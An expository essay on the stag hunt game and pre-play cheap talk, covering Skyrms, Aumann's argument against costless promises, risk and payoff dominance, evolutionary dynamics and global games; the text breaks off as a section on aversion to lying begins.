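# The Stag Hunt and Pre-Play Signalling: How Costless Signals Can Bring About Cooperation

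## What is a stag hunt, and what is a costless signal?

The stag hunt is a game in which each player either joins a common venture or chooses a smaller reward that they can get alone. As in other games studied in game theory, each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. If all join, everyone does better than they would have with the safe option, but anyone who joins alone gets little or nothing. Philosophers and economists use the game to model cooperation among people who would gladly work together but cannot be sure of one another. A costless signal, which economists call cheap talk, is a message that a player sends before choosing. Sending it does not reduce the player's payoff or commit the player to a choice. Because a false message is as easy to send as a true one, it is not obvious that such signals can help players cooperate.

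### The hunters, the oarsmen and the meadow

The name comes from a short passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality Among Men* about early humans who are just beginning to act together. Everyone in a hunting party sees that they will catch the deer only if each man stays at his post. But when a hare comes within reach of one of them, he goes after it "without scruple", and once he has it he hardly cares that the others have lost their deer. Rousseau's explanation is that men at that stage scarcely thought about the next day. He adds that such hunting would need a language not much more refined than that of rooks or monkeys, so cries and gestures would be enough.

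The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, noted that the story doesn't specify what a hare is worth against a share of the deer, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put, or whether two hunters might chase the same hare. He filled these gaps by assuming that each hunter can choose only deer or hare, that nobody can bring down a deer alone, and that the chance of catching a hare does not depend on the others. Under these assumptions, shortsightedness is not needed to explain why a hunter goes for the hare, because even one with perfect foresight may do so if he expects the others to go for theirs.

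Skyrms finds the same structure twice in David Hume. In the first case, two men row a boat by a kind of agreement, "tho' they have never given promises to each other". If both row, both get what they want most. If one stops, the boat goes nowhere and the other wastes his effort. In the second case, two neighbours want to drain a meadow they own in common. They can do it because each can tell what the other is thinking and sees that his own failure would end the project. Hume thought a thousand people could not. Skyrms reads this as the problem of trust multiplied by numbers, which is right but incomplete. Hume also argues that each of the thousand will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. That is a temptation to cheat, which the two-person stag hunt does not contain.

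### Payoffs and equilibrium

To turn the story into a game, we need a player's payoff in each of the four possible outcomes.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts stag** | a | b |
| **Player hunts hare** | c | d |

The game is a stag hunt when a > c ≥ d > b. Each hunter prefers a shared stag to a hare, and a hare to nothing. If c equals d, a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does. If c is greater than d, a hare hunter does a little better when the partner hunts stag, because nobody else is competing for the hares. Skyrms counts both cases as stag hunts because both contain the same conflict between mutual benefit and personal risk.

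Three sets of numbers recur in the literature on signalling.

| | Both hunt stag (a) | Stag alone (b) | Hare, partner hunts stag (c) | Both hunt hare (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Aumann's game | 9 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 15-point game | 15 | 0 | 8 | 7 |

The basic game is Skyrms's own. The second set of payoffs comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who used it to argue that a promise to hunt stag gives the listener no information. The economists Farrell and Rabin (1996) retell his example in *Cheap Talk*, with two hunters called Artemis and Calliope. If Artemis hunts rabbits, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and 7 when Calliope competes for the rabbits. Aumann's argument depends on that one-point difference. The 15-point game, which Skyrms used in simulations of signalling, raises the value of a shared stag from 9 to 15 and keeps Aumann's other payoffs. Against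 a partner equally likely to hunt stag or rabbits, either choice then earns 7.5 on average.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only his or her own. In the basic game one can simply check each combination. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, and a player who switched would get 3. If both hunt hare, each gets 3, and a player who switched would get 0. So both of these are equilibria. If one hunts stag and the other hare, both regret it: the stag hunter could have had 3 instead of 0, the hare hunter 4 instead of 3. (There is also an equilibrium in which each player hunts stag with probability 3/4, since stag then earns 4 × 3/4 = 3, exactly what hare earns. It will come back below as a tipping point.)

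All-stag gives every player more than all-hare does, so game theorists call it payoff-dominant. But players may not reach it, because all-hare is also an equilibrium and, in the basic game, the safer one. Skyrms sees the whole problem of the social contract in these two equilibria. The state of nature has to be an equilibrium, or people could easily leave it, and life under the contract has to be one too, or the contract would not last.

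### The prisoner's dilemma, and how repetition changes it

The stag hunt is easy to confuse with the prisoner's dilemma, the better-known model of cooperation, because in both, mutual cooperation beats mutual non-cooperation. The games differ in what a player wants to do when the partner cooperates. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, shows this difference with three versions of a rowing boat, changing only the payoffs for not cooperating.

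| | Cooperate, partner cooperates | Cooperate, partner defects | Defect, partner cooperates | Defect, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's delight | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In the first boat, each man has a pair of oars and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. Either would row alone if he had to, and each would rather help if the other is rowing, so cooperation is easy. In the second boat, they sit side by side with one oar each. A man rowing alone turns the boat in circles, so rowing is worthwhile only if the other man rows too. In Skyrms's third boat, each man again has a pair of oars, but there is no dinner and both are very tired. Both would prefer to get home, but each prefers not to row whatever the other does.

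With payoffs labelled as in the stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma has c > a > d > b. Defecting pays 4 against a cooperator, where cooperating would pay 3, and 2 against a defector, where cooperating would pay 1, so a player does better by defecting whatever they believe about the partner. All-defect is the only equilibrium, although it leaves both players with 2 when they could have had 3. In a stag hunt, by contrast, a player who was certain of the partner's cooperation would cooperate too, and a message might conceivably provide that assurance. Farrell and Rabin point out that a message cannot bring about cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, because even a player who fully believes the other's promise to cooperate still does better by defecting. They add that people in experiments with moderate stakes often behave as if they wanted to cooperate provided the other does. For such people,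 a game with the money payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma can actually be closer to a stag hunt.

Repetition can produce the same change with entirely selfish players. Skyrms takes the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4, 2 and supposes that after every round there is a 0.6 chance of another with the same partner. The expected number of rounds, counting the first, is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. He allows two strategies. "Trigger" cooperates until the partner defects and from then on always defects; "Always Defect" explains itself. The expected totals are:

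- Trigger against Trigger: 3 in every round, so 3 × 2.5 = 7.5.
- Trigger against Always Defect: 1 in the first round, then 2 in each of the 1.5 further rounds expected, so 1 + 3 = 4.
- Always Defect against Trigger: 4 in the first round, then 2 a round, so 4 + 3 = 7.
- Always Defect against itself: 2 × 2.5 = 5.

With a, b, c, d = 7.5, 4, 7, 5, this is a stag hunt. It is now best to play Trigger against a Trigger player, because exploiting them for one round gains 1 but loses more than that in later cooperation. This holds only if the chance of another round, w, is high enough. Cooperating with a Trigger player is worth 3/(1 − w) and betraying one is worth 4 + 2w/(1 − w), so cooperation is worth more only when w is above 0.5. Skyrms notes that below 0.5 the repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

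Skyrms credits the informal version of this argument to Thomas Hobbes and Hume, who both held that a person who breaks his word today loses future dealings as a result. But Always Defect is still an equilibrium, and it is still the safe choice. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, Trigger averages 5.75 and Always Defect averages 6, so defection spreads. The analysis also depends partly on allowing only two strategies, since allowing more would add further equilibria.

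A prisoner's dilemma can also become a stag hunt when the players have no foresight. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, describes a model by the biologist John Maynard Smith in which mice settle in haystacks, two founders to a stack, and play a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs (2, 0, 3, 1) are numbers of offspring. If the stacks last for two generations, a cooperator who founds a stack with another cooperator leaves 4 descendants, while one who shares it with a defector leaves none. A defector leaves 3 with a cooperator and 1 with another defector. The founders' game, with payoffs 4, 0, 3, 1, is therefore a stag hunt. So some well-known solutions to the prisoner's dilemma turn it into a stag hunt, which still has to be solved, and that seems to me the best reason to give the stag hunt so much attention.

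### Costless signals

Farrell and Rabin define cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect what the listener believes. A costly signal, such as a degree that only able people find worth the trouble, can be convincing because it is costly. A binding promise changes the payoffs for breaking it, and a verifiable statement can be checked before anyone acts on it. Cheap talk has none of these features. According to the economist Vincent Crawford's *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (1998), the sender can lie without cost or later punishment, but also has no way to commit to telling the truth. The message doesn't change any payoffs directly, but it can change what both players get by changing how the listener acts.

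People can use cheap talk to share private information or to announce what they intend to do. In a stag hunt both players know the payoffs, so only their intentions are worth talking about.

Suppose each player sends either A or B, both at the same time, before they hunt. A strategy now specifies which signal to send, what to hunt after receiving A and what to hunt after receiving B, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies instead of 2. With three signals there are 3 × 2³ = 24, and with m signals there are m × 2^m. One of the eight is "send A, hunt stag on receiving A, hunt hare on receiving B". Two players who follow it both hunt stag and, in the basic game, get 4 each. If one of them meets a player whose strategy is "send B and hunt stag regardless", the first receives B, hunts hare and gets 3, while the second hunts stag alone and gets 0. The payoffs don't give A or B any meaning, so the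 signals could be words, gestures or coloured hats.

The equilibria of the original game remain equilibria when signals are added. Suppose everyone picks a signal at random and hunts hare whatever signal comes back. A player gains nothing by sending a different signal, because the partner ignores it. Hunting stag in response to some signal doesn't help either, because the partner still hunts hare, so the player earns 0 instead of 3. Ignoring the signals and hunting hare is therefore an equilibrium, and the same reasoning applies to ignoring the signals and hunting stag. Game theorists call these babbling equilibria. Every game with cheap talk has at least one, and Wolitzky (2024) adds in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT that some games, such as those where one side's gain is the other's loss, have no other kind.

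Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd when the players share a language and have no reason to lie. In their example, a job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, while the firm thinks the two equally likely. Both sides want her in the demanding job if her ability is high and in the easy one if it is low, so she can just tell the firm which it is. But there is also a babbling equilibrium, in which the firm treats whatever she says as noise and gives her the easy job, because that job is worth 1.5 to the firm on average and the demanding one only 0.5. In another equilibrium, she says "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, and the firm understands the code. Farrell and Rabin argue that real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them believed.

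This is surely right about people who speak the same language, but the game itself does not include a shared language. Crawford explains that the standard methods for ruling out implausible equilibria use only payoffs, so they cannot distinguish between costless messages, which all have the same payoffs. Something else must explain how players get out of babbling. It could be a language they already share, or a history in which signals that began as noise acquired a use. Studying such a history requires a model of how behaviour changes over time.

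### Populations that change

Evolutionary game theory replaces the two reasoning players with a large population whose members meet in random pairs, each with a fixed strategy. Strategies that earn more become more common, though the change need not be genetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes how it could happen through imitation. Each person compares their last payoff with a randomly chosen person's and, if the other person did better, copies that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

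That rule yields the replicator dynamics, the most widely used model of such change. If p is the share of the population using a strategy, W the average payoff of that strategy and W̄ the average payoff in the whole population, then p changes at the rate

dp/dt = p (W − W̄).

(Some versions divide the right-hand side by W̄, which changes the speed but not the direction.) In the basic game, let p be the share of stag hunters. A stag hunter earns 4p on average and a hare hunter earns 3, so the equation becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4p − 3). The sign depends only on the last bracket. Above p = 3/4, stag hunting spreads until everyone does it, and below 3/4 it dies out.

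A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a population ends up in that state. In the basic game, the basin of all-stag is p > 3/4, and the basin of all-hare is p < 3/4, which is three times as large. With eight strategies instead of two, a starting point is a list of eight shares, and researchers often estimate a basin's size by running a computer simulation from many random starting points and counting how many runs end in each state.

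The replicator dynamics has a blind spot: a strategy that nobody uses can never appear. A population of hare hunters without a single stag hunter stays as it is for that reason alone, whatever the payoffs. Hence a separate test, which Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the early 1970s and which asks what happens when a few mutants turn up with a new strategy. Write π(x, y) for the payoff of strategy x against strategy y. A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy m,

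π(s, s) > π(m, s), or π(s, s) = π(m, s) and π(s, m) > π(m, m).

Mutants are rare at first, so both types mostly meet s, and their payoffs against s are compared first. The rare meetings with other mutants matter only if the two types tie against s. Skyrms observes that both acts pass this test in the stag hunt without signals, because a lone stag hunter does worse than the hare hunters around it, and a lone hare hunter does worse than the stag hunters around it. Neutral stability is the weaker condition in which the last > becomes ≥, so mutants may do as well as the strategy they have entered, but no better.

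Once players can signal, the weaker condition, neutral stability, is usually the one that matters. Take a population in which everyone sends A and hunts stag whatever signal comes back, and add a few mutants who also send A and hunt stag on receiving A, but would hunt hare on receiving B. Nobody sends B, so every meeting pays both sides 4. The mutants do as well as the original strategy, which is therefore not evolutionarily stable. Any strategy that always sends the same signal fails in the same way, because when everyone uses it, it never has to respond to any other signal. The original strategy is still neutrally stable, since a mutant that earns 4 against it must be hunting stag with it, and no mutant can earn more than 4. But the shares of the two types can drift, without affecting anyone's payoff, until somebody sends B.

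## Why do players who would all gain from stag hunting end up hunting hare?

Without signals, a hunter has only a guess about what the partner will do. How sure does the hunter need to be before stag is the better choice? Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then pays pa + (1 − p)b on average, and hunting hare pays pc + (1 − p)d. Stag pays more when

p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b),

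which is the same as

p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

The right-hand side is the stag threshold, which depends on two possible losses. A player who hunts hare while the partner hunts stag misses out on a − c, and a player who hunts stag while the partner hunts hare misses out on d − b. The larger the second loss is relative to the first, the more confident a player must be that the partner will hunt stag before hunting stag too.

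In the basic game the threshold is 3/(1 + 3) = 3/4. In Aumann's game it is 7/(1 + 7) = 7/8, so a hunter who is 85% sure that the partner will hunt stag should still hunt hare, even though each would get 9 if both hunted stag and only 7 if both hunted hare. In the 15-point game the threshold is 7/(7 + 7) = 1/2.

A threshold near 1 can make the better equilibrium look unattractive. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) ask whether the reader would take a bet that wins $10,000 if a second person accepts a similar bet, but loses $90,000 if that person declines. If declining pays nothing, this is a stag hunt with a threshold of 0.9. They suspect many people would hesitate even after talking it over with the other person.

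### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

All-stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium in all three games. Risk dominance is a different way of ranking the two equilibria. It comes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, whose 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* tried to find a single rational solution for every game. In a two-player stag hunt, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action earns more on average against a partner who is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. Hare is therefore risk-dominant whenever the stag threshold is above 1/2. Against such a partner, stag earns an average of 2 and hare earns 3 in the basic game, while stag earns 4.5 and hare earns 7.5 in Aumann's game.

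Harsanyi and Selten originally defined risk dominance by comparing losses. For each equilibrium, they multiplied together what each player would lose by being the only one to deviate. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In Aumann's game, a player who deviates from all-stag loses 9 − 8 = 1, and one who deviates from all-hare loses 7 − 0 = 7. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 for all-stag and 7 × 7 = 49 for all-hare, so all-hare is risk-dominant. It is also risk-dominant in the basic game, by 9 to 1, but in the 15-point game the two products are equal.

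To explain why a player should treat the partner as equally likely to do either thing, Harsanyi and Selten start with the players' beliefs about which equilibrium is the solution. Suppose each player thinks that the partner already knows the solution, and the player gives some probability z to its being all-stag. In the basic game, such a player hunts stag only if z is above 3/4. The partner doesn't know z and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and so expects stag with probability 1/4. Both players reason this way, so both expect stag with a probability well below 3/4, and both hunt hare.

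Unlike payoff dominance, risk dominance depends only on what each player would want to do in response to the other. If each player in Aumann's game gets 3 extra points whenever the partner hunts hare, regardless of the player's own choice, the payoffs a, b, c, d become 9, 3, 8, 10. Best responses and the 7/8 threshold stay the same, but all-hare now gives each player 10 points and all-stag gives 9, so all-hare becomes payoff-dominant. A player choosing alone has no reason to consider the 3 extra points, because the player's own choice doesn't affect them. *Strategic Equilibrium* (Van Damme, 2002), a survey of solution concepts, therefore describes risk dominance as resting on "strictly individualistic rationality considerations", while payoff dominance needs some kind of collective rationality.

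Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless ranked payoff dominance first. Where the two criteria conflict, as in the basic game and Aumann's game, their theory selects all-stag. One argument for that choice, which draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, is that the players would talk each other into hunting stag if they could talk, and since both know this, they can act on it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming collective rationality. Harsanyi and Selten were uneasy about the ranking themselves. In a postscript to their 1988 book, they wrote that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality must include it in the definition, because free communication "in itself might not help".

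Harsanyi later changed his mind and, as van Damme reports, proposed to leave out payoff comparisons between equilibria. His replacement theory, *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from these incentives how likely each equilibrium is, and selects the most likely one. Van Damme mentions no similar change by Selten, who in the same year published axioms for measuring risk dominance in some larger games.

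Harsanyi's later position is easier to defend if the theory is about individuals who choose separately. But risk dominance makes its own assumption, that players' starting beliefs are evenly spread. People who have hunted stag together for years, or who have always seen one another hunt hare, will not start with such beliefs. Sefton and Yavaş note that laboratory subjects tend to play the worse equilibrium when the better one is risk-dominated, so the criterion does describe something about how strangers behave. A fuller theory has to explain where players' expectations come from.

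### A population that learns from its payoffs

In a population, past play can take the place of a guess about what others will do. Under the replicator dynamics, stag hunting in the basic game takes over if more than 3/4 of the population hunts stag at the start, and dies out if less than 3/4 does. A population that starts with 70% stag hunters therefore ends up all hunting hare, even though everyone would have been better off if the other 30% had joined the majority. At the start, stag hunters earn 2.8 on average and hare hunters earn 3, and this gap widens as stag hunters become rarer.

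A few cooperators cannot reverse this. If 1% of a hare-hunting population begins to hunt stag, each of them meets another stag hunter about once in a hundred meetings and earns 0.04 on average, while everyone else earns 3. Their share of the population shrinks at a rate of about 3 per unit of time. A few hare hunters in a stag-hunting population also disappear, but at a rate of only about 1. These rates match the 3 and 1 in Harsanyi and Selten's comparison of losses.

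When Skyrms asks how a population in this model can get from hare hunting to stag hunting, he answers, "you can't!" He adds that the same is true of a large class of other adaptive processes, since hunting hare always has the higher payoff when nearly everyone hunts hare. This result depends on random pairing. If the few stag hunters met one another more often than they would by chance, their payoff would be higher than 0.04.

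### Rare mistakes and the very long run

So far, the outcome has depended entirely on where the population starts, but in 1993 two separate lines of work suggested that in the very long run it might not. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which successful strategies spread but individuals also occasionally change strategy at random. H. Peyton Young reached a similar result with a different model of learning. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population playing it can resist a single small group of mutants. In these models the mutations never stop, so eventually many will happen at once.

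Suppose 20 people play the basic game in rounds, and each person meets all 19 others in every round. After each round, everyone adopts the act that earned more on average, except that each person has a small chance of doing the opposite by mistake. If z people hunt stag, each of them meets z − 1 other stag hunters and averages 4(z − 1)/19, while hare hunters get 3. Stag hunting therefore earns more when z is at least 16, and hare hunting earns more otherwise.

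It follows that five simultaneous mistakes are enough to break up all-stag: they leave 15 stag hunters, who do worse than the five hare hunters, and in the next round everyone turns to hare. To break up all-hare takes 16 simultaneous mistakes. The same count for all three games gives:

| | Stag threshold | Mistakes that break up all-stag | Mistakes that break up all-hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 3/4 | 5 | 16 |
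| Aumann's game | 7/8 | 3 | 18 |
| 15-point game | 1/2 | 10 | 11 |

(The 15-point game is not quite a tie because a stag hunter, who cannot meet himself, has one fewer stag hunter to meet than a hare hunter has.)

If ε is the chance that any one person makes a mistake, then for small ε the chance of leaving all-stag in a given round of the basic game is roughly 15,504 × ε⁵, where 15,504 is the number of ways to choose five people out of 20. The chance of leaving all-hare is roughly 4,845 × ε¹⁶. This second chance falls far faster as ε shrinks, so the proportion of time the population spends at all-hare rises towards 1. Mailath and colleagues call an equilibrium that survives in this way a long-run equilibrium, and others call it stochastically stable. In two-player, two-act games like these, it is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which has the larger basin of attraction and so takes more mistakes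 to leave.

Skyrms finds this discouraging because chance variation was supposed to explain how people get out of the state of nature, but it seems to explain only how a social contract could decay back into it. The decay looks different, however, when we consider the expected waiting times.

| Chance of a mistake | Expected wait to leave all-stag | Expected wait to leave all-hare |
|---|---|---|
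| 1 in 10 | 23 rounds | 3 × 10¹² rounds |
| 1 in 100 | 730,000 rounds | 2 × 10²⁸ rounds |

If 20 stag hunters play one round a day and each makes a mistake one time in a hundred, they can expect to keep hunting stag for about 2,000 years. In a population of 100, 25 people must make a mistake in the same round before the group abandons stag hunting, and the expected wait rises to about 10²⁴ years. The prediction that a population will nearly always be found hunting hare is correct for this model, but only over periods longer than any real population would last. Over any shorter period, what people do depends mostly on what they were doing at the start. The wait is shorter in some other versions, such as those where people revise their choices only occasionally, so that mistakes can accumulate, or where they meet only their neighbours, as in a model by the economist Glenn Ellison.

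The selection of all-hare also requires mistakes to be about equally common in both states, which they might not be. People who are doing well have less reason to experiment, and stag hunters do better than hare hunters. Suppose each person in the basic game makes a mistake one time in 10 when everyone hunts hare, but only one time in 10,000 when everyone hunts stag. Sixteen simultaneous mistakes when everyone hunts hare are then about 2,000 times as likely as five when everyone hunts stag, and the population spends over 99.9% of its time hunting stag. Such a large difference is an extreme assumption, but it shows that the number of mistakes determines which state is selected only if their probabilities are comparable.

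### Slight doubt about the payoffs

Risk dominance also determines the players' choices in a model with no population, learning or mistakes. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, consider two rational players who meet once. In what they call a global game, chance picks the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small private error. They prove that in games with two players and two acts, the players must choose the risk-dominant act as the errors shrink to zero.

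Their paper on stag hunts illustrates the argument with hunters who look around the forest to judge how many hares there are. We can apply it to the basic game, where a shared stag is worth 4 and a lone stag hunt 0, by letting the value of a hare, h, vary from day to day. It is equally likely to be anything from somewhat below 0, when a hare is more trouble than it is worth, to somewhat above 4. Each hunter's estimate of h may be off by up to 0.1 either way, and neither hunter sees the other's estimate.

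A hunter whose estimate is above 4 hunts hare whatever his partner does. A hunter whose estimate is 3.95 would slightly prefer a shared stag, but there is a 28% chance that his partner's estimate is above 4 and that the partner will therefore hunt hare. Stag is then worth at most 0.72 × 4, or about 2.9, so he does better with a hare. The same reasoning applies to every estimate down to about 3.85. Both hunters can work this out, so 3.85 becomes the new threshold. A hunter whose estimate is just below it also does better with a hare, because his partner's estimate may be above it. Repeating the argument lowers the threshold to 3.73 and then 3.62.

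The border stops moving at 2. A hunter whose estimate is exactly on the border thinks the partner's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it, so hunting stag is worth half of 4, the same as a hare when h is 2. A matching argument starts from estimates below 0, where stag is better whatever the partner does, and works up to 2. Each hunter therefore hunts stag when their estimate is below 2 and hare when it is above 2. With h fixed, the stag threshold is h/4, so the switch comes where the threshold passes 1/2. In the basic game h is 3, so both hunters hunt hare.

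Players may hunt hare even though each is certain that a hare is worth less than a share of the stag, because this is not common knowledge. A hunter who estimates a hare's value at 3 knows that the partner's estimate is at most 3.2. But a partner who estimated 3.2 would think the first hunter's estimate might be 3.4, and after five such steps the chain reaches 4, where hunting hare is the only sensible choice. Van Damme and Carlsson describe these extreme cases as having a remote influence on all the cases in between. If the hunters could rule out in advance that a hare is ever worth more than a share of the stag, the argument for hunting hare would have no extreme case to start from.

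The size of the errors doesn't change the switching point, but smaller errors require the hunters to reason through more steps. Bringing the border from 4 to just below 3 takes about 11 steps with errors of up to 0.1, and about a hundred with errors of up to 0.01. Sefton and Yavaş tested people on a different game that also requires step-by-step elimination, and their results fit the idea that people carry it through only a limited number of steps. The argument is therefore least believable as an account of how two actual hunters think when the uncertainty is smallest, which is where the theorem is supposed to apply. A hunter could still follow the resulting rule, "stag if hares are scarce, hare otherwise", without having derived it.

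*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the theorem to games with any number of players and acts, provided that a higher choice by one player makes a higher choice more attractive to the others. Vanishing errors still leave a single outcome, but which one may depend on how the errors are distributed. *Playing it Safe* (2023) adds that the original theorem does not settle whether the same outcome is selected when the players' attitude to risk changes. In the 15-point game, suppose the payoffs are amounts of meat and a hunter values each amount at its square root, so that every extra portion matters less than the one before. The stag threshold then rises from 0.5 to about 0.72, and hare is clearly favoured instead of tied with stag. No such adjustment is needed if the payoffs already measure how much the hunter values each outcome.

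The kind of uncertainty matters most. In the global game, both hunters estimate the same thing, so their estimates rise and fall together. Van Damme and Carlsson point out that Rousseau's story suggests a different kind of uncertainty, in which a hare happens to run past one hunter and not the other. Suppose that each hunter in the basic game has an independent chance ε of coming across a hare so good that he will take it whatever his partner does, and that ordinary hares are still worth 3. If both hunt stag except when that happens, a stag hunter expects 4(1 − ε), which is at least 3 when ε is at most 1/4. Stag hunting is then still an equilibrium, and so is always hunting hare. This kind of uncertainty selects neither, and van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the appropriate kind must depend on the situation.

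Stag hunting can still be rational when the payoffs are known. The global-game argument rules it out at h = 3, but only for players who have that doubt about the payoffs and expect each other to follow the reasoning to the end. In the basic game, a hunter who is 80% sure that the partner will hunt stag does better by hunting stag too, and two hunters who are both that sure will both get 4. Skyrms says that such players need "a measure of trust". By the stag threshold, each must put the probability that the other will hunt stag at 3/4 or more in Skyrms's game and 7/8 or more in Aumann's.

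## Can a promise that costs nothing be believed?

A player can try to make a partner confident enough to hunt stag by saying "I will hunt stag". In a 1990 essay, *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, Aumann argued that in this game the announcement should make no difference.

### Aumann's argument

Suppose Artemis can speak to Calliope before the hunt, but Calliope cannot reply. Calliope knows the payoffs, so she can work out what Artemis would say in each of two cases.

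If Artemis means to hunt stag, she gets 9 with Calliope's help and 0 without it. If she means to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7.

Artemis therefore says "stag" in both cases, and Calliope learns nothing from hearing it. If Calliope thought there was a 60% chance of Artemis hunting stag before hearing this, she still thinks so afterwards. That is below the stag threshold of 7/8, so she hunts rabbits. Artemis can foresee this and hunts rabbits as well. Stronger words would not help a sincere Artemis, because an insincere one would use them too.

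*Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) points out that Artemis may plan to hunt rabbits, even though a shared stag is worth more to her, because she doubts that Calliope will believe her. Let r be the chance that Calliope believes her and hunts stag. Artemis then expects 9r from hunting stag and 8r + 7(1 − r) = 7 + r from hunting rabbits. If r is below 7/8, she does best to say "stag" and hunt rabbits. She need not intend to cheat Calliope. She hunts rabbits to protect herself in case Calliope ignores her, and she gets an extra point if Calliope believes her.

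Aumann's argument works only if c is greater than d. In the basic game both are 3, so a hare hunter gains nothing by making the partner hunt stag and has no reason to lie. Aumann's reason for ignoring the word "stag" therefore doesn't apply, but the word may still be uninformative, because the hunter has no reason to tell the truth either.

Whether the promise can be believed depends on how the partner's choice affects a hare hunter, which is separate from how tempting hare is. Suppose each player in Aumann's game loses one point whenever the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then yields 8 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare yields 7 whatever the partner does. The stag threshold is still 7/8, but Aumann's argument no longer applies because the partner's choice doesn't affect a hare hunter. The promise is therefore easier to believe, even though the shared stag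 is worth less.

In many real stag hunts, a player who plans to defect still gains if the others cooperate, so he has a reason to promise cooperation whatever he intends to do. Baliga and Morris give the example of a bank's depositors, each of whom wants the others to leave their money in, whatever he plans to do with his own. The same problem arises in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when players choose between Trigger and Always Defect. A player who always defects has a reason to promise to play Trigger, because he gets 7 against a Trigger player and only 5 against another defector.

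### Two tests of a promise

Farrell and Rabin distinguish two tests that a listener might apply to a message. A message is self-committing if the sender would want to act on it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when the sender means to act on it. In their simplest example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together and don't much care where. Susan's message, "I'm off to Eatery 2", passes both tests. If she expects Roberto to believe it, she wants to go there, and if she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe it.

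| Promise | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm off to Eatery 2" | Yes | Yes |
| "I will hunt stag", basic game | Yes | Yes, but only because a hare hunter is indifferent |
| "I will hunt stag", Aumann's game | Yes | No |
| "I will cooperate", prisoner's dilemma | No | No |

Farrell argued in 1988 that the first test is enough. In their joint article, Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but still "suspect" that talk will do "a good deal" to bring the two hunters to the stag. They compare the hunters to two firms, one of which proposes that both cut output to keep prices high. The proposal can be self-committing if each firm threatens to return to full production when the other cheats. It is usually not self-signalling, since a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to cut output. Yet competition law discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin think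 it is right to treat them as dangerous. This is fair evidence that a promise can work without being self-signalling, though rival firms deal with each other for years, while Artemis and Calliope meet only once.

A suspicion is not an explanation, however. To explain why talk should work in Aumann's game, we have to add something to the assumptions.

### Speaking before deciding

Farrell's reply to Aumann concerns whether the sender chooses an action before or after sending the message. Schlag and Vida (2013) analyse both cases in *Commitments, Intentions, Truth and Nash Equilibria*.

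Suppose first that Artemis secretly chooses what to hunt and then speaks. If she has chosen rabbits, she gains a point by persuading Calliope that she chose stag. Here Farrell agrees with Aumann. Now suppose she speaks first and chooses afterwards. If she says "stag" and Calliope believes her, Calliope hunts stag, and Artemis keeps her word because hunting stag earns her 9 and hunting rabbits earns her 8. If she says "rabbits" and Calliope believes her, both hunt rabbits. Either statement comes true if Calliope believes it, so Artemis says "stag", which earns her more.

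*Believing When Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2020) adds a rule that listeners believe a speaker whenever the speaker's possible statements would all be true if believed. Under this rule, all-stag is the only outcome when Artemis speaks before choosing. She need not even say "stag", since both players know that she could have said it and that Calliope would have believed her. This is close to the older argument that players who would talk each other into hunting stag can hunt it without talking. If Artemis speaks after choosing, all three equilibria of the original game remain, including all-hare.

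Cooperation depends mostly on the rule about belief, because it isn't enough for the messages to have some meaning. Suppose that after one message each player hunts stag with probability 7/8, which is an equilibrium in Aumann's game, and after another both hunt rabbits. Artemis prefers the first message because it gives her an average of 7.875 instead of 7, and Calliope is right to treat the two differently. But even after the first message, both hunt stag only 77% of the time.

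Calliope also usually can't tell whether Artemis has already made up her mind. If Artemis expects Calliope to ignore her, she may have settled on rabbits before she speaks. Farrell's reply works if Artemis is at least 7/8 sure that Calliope will believe her, but it doesn't explain how she came to be so sure. Ellingsen and Östling cite a result by the economist Pei-yu Lo that shows this gap. If both players are rational and know that they share a language, the speaker never says "hare", but either act may still follow "stag".

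### A dislike of lying

Farrell and Rabin remark that real people lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. How much would people have to dislike lying for a promise to play stag to be credible?

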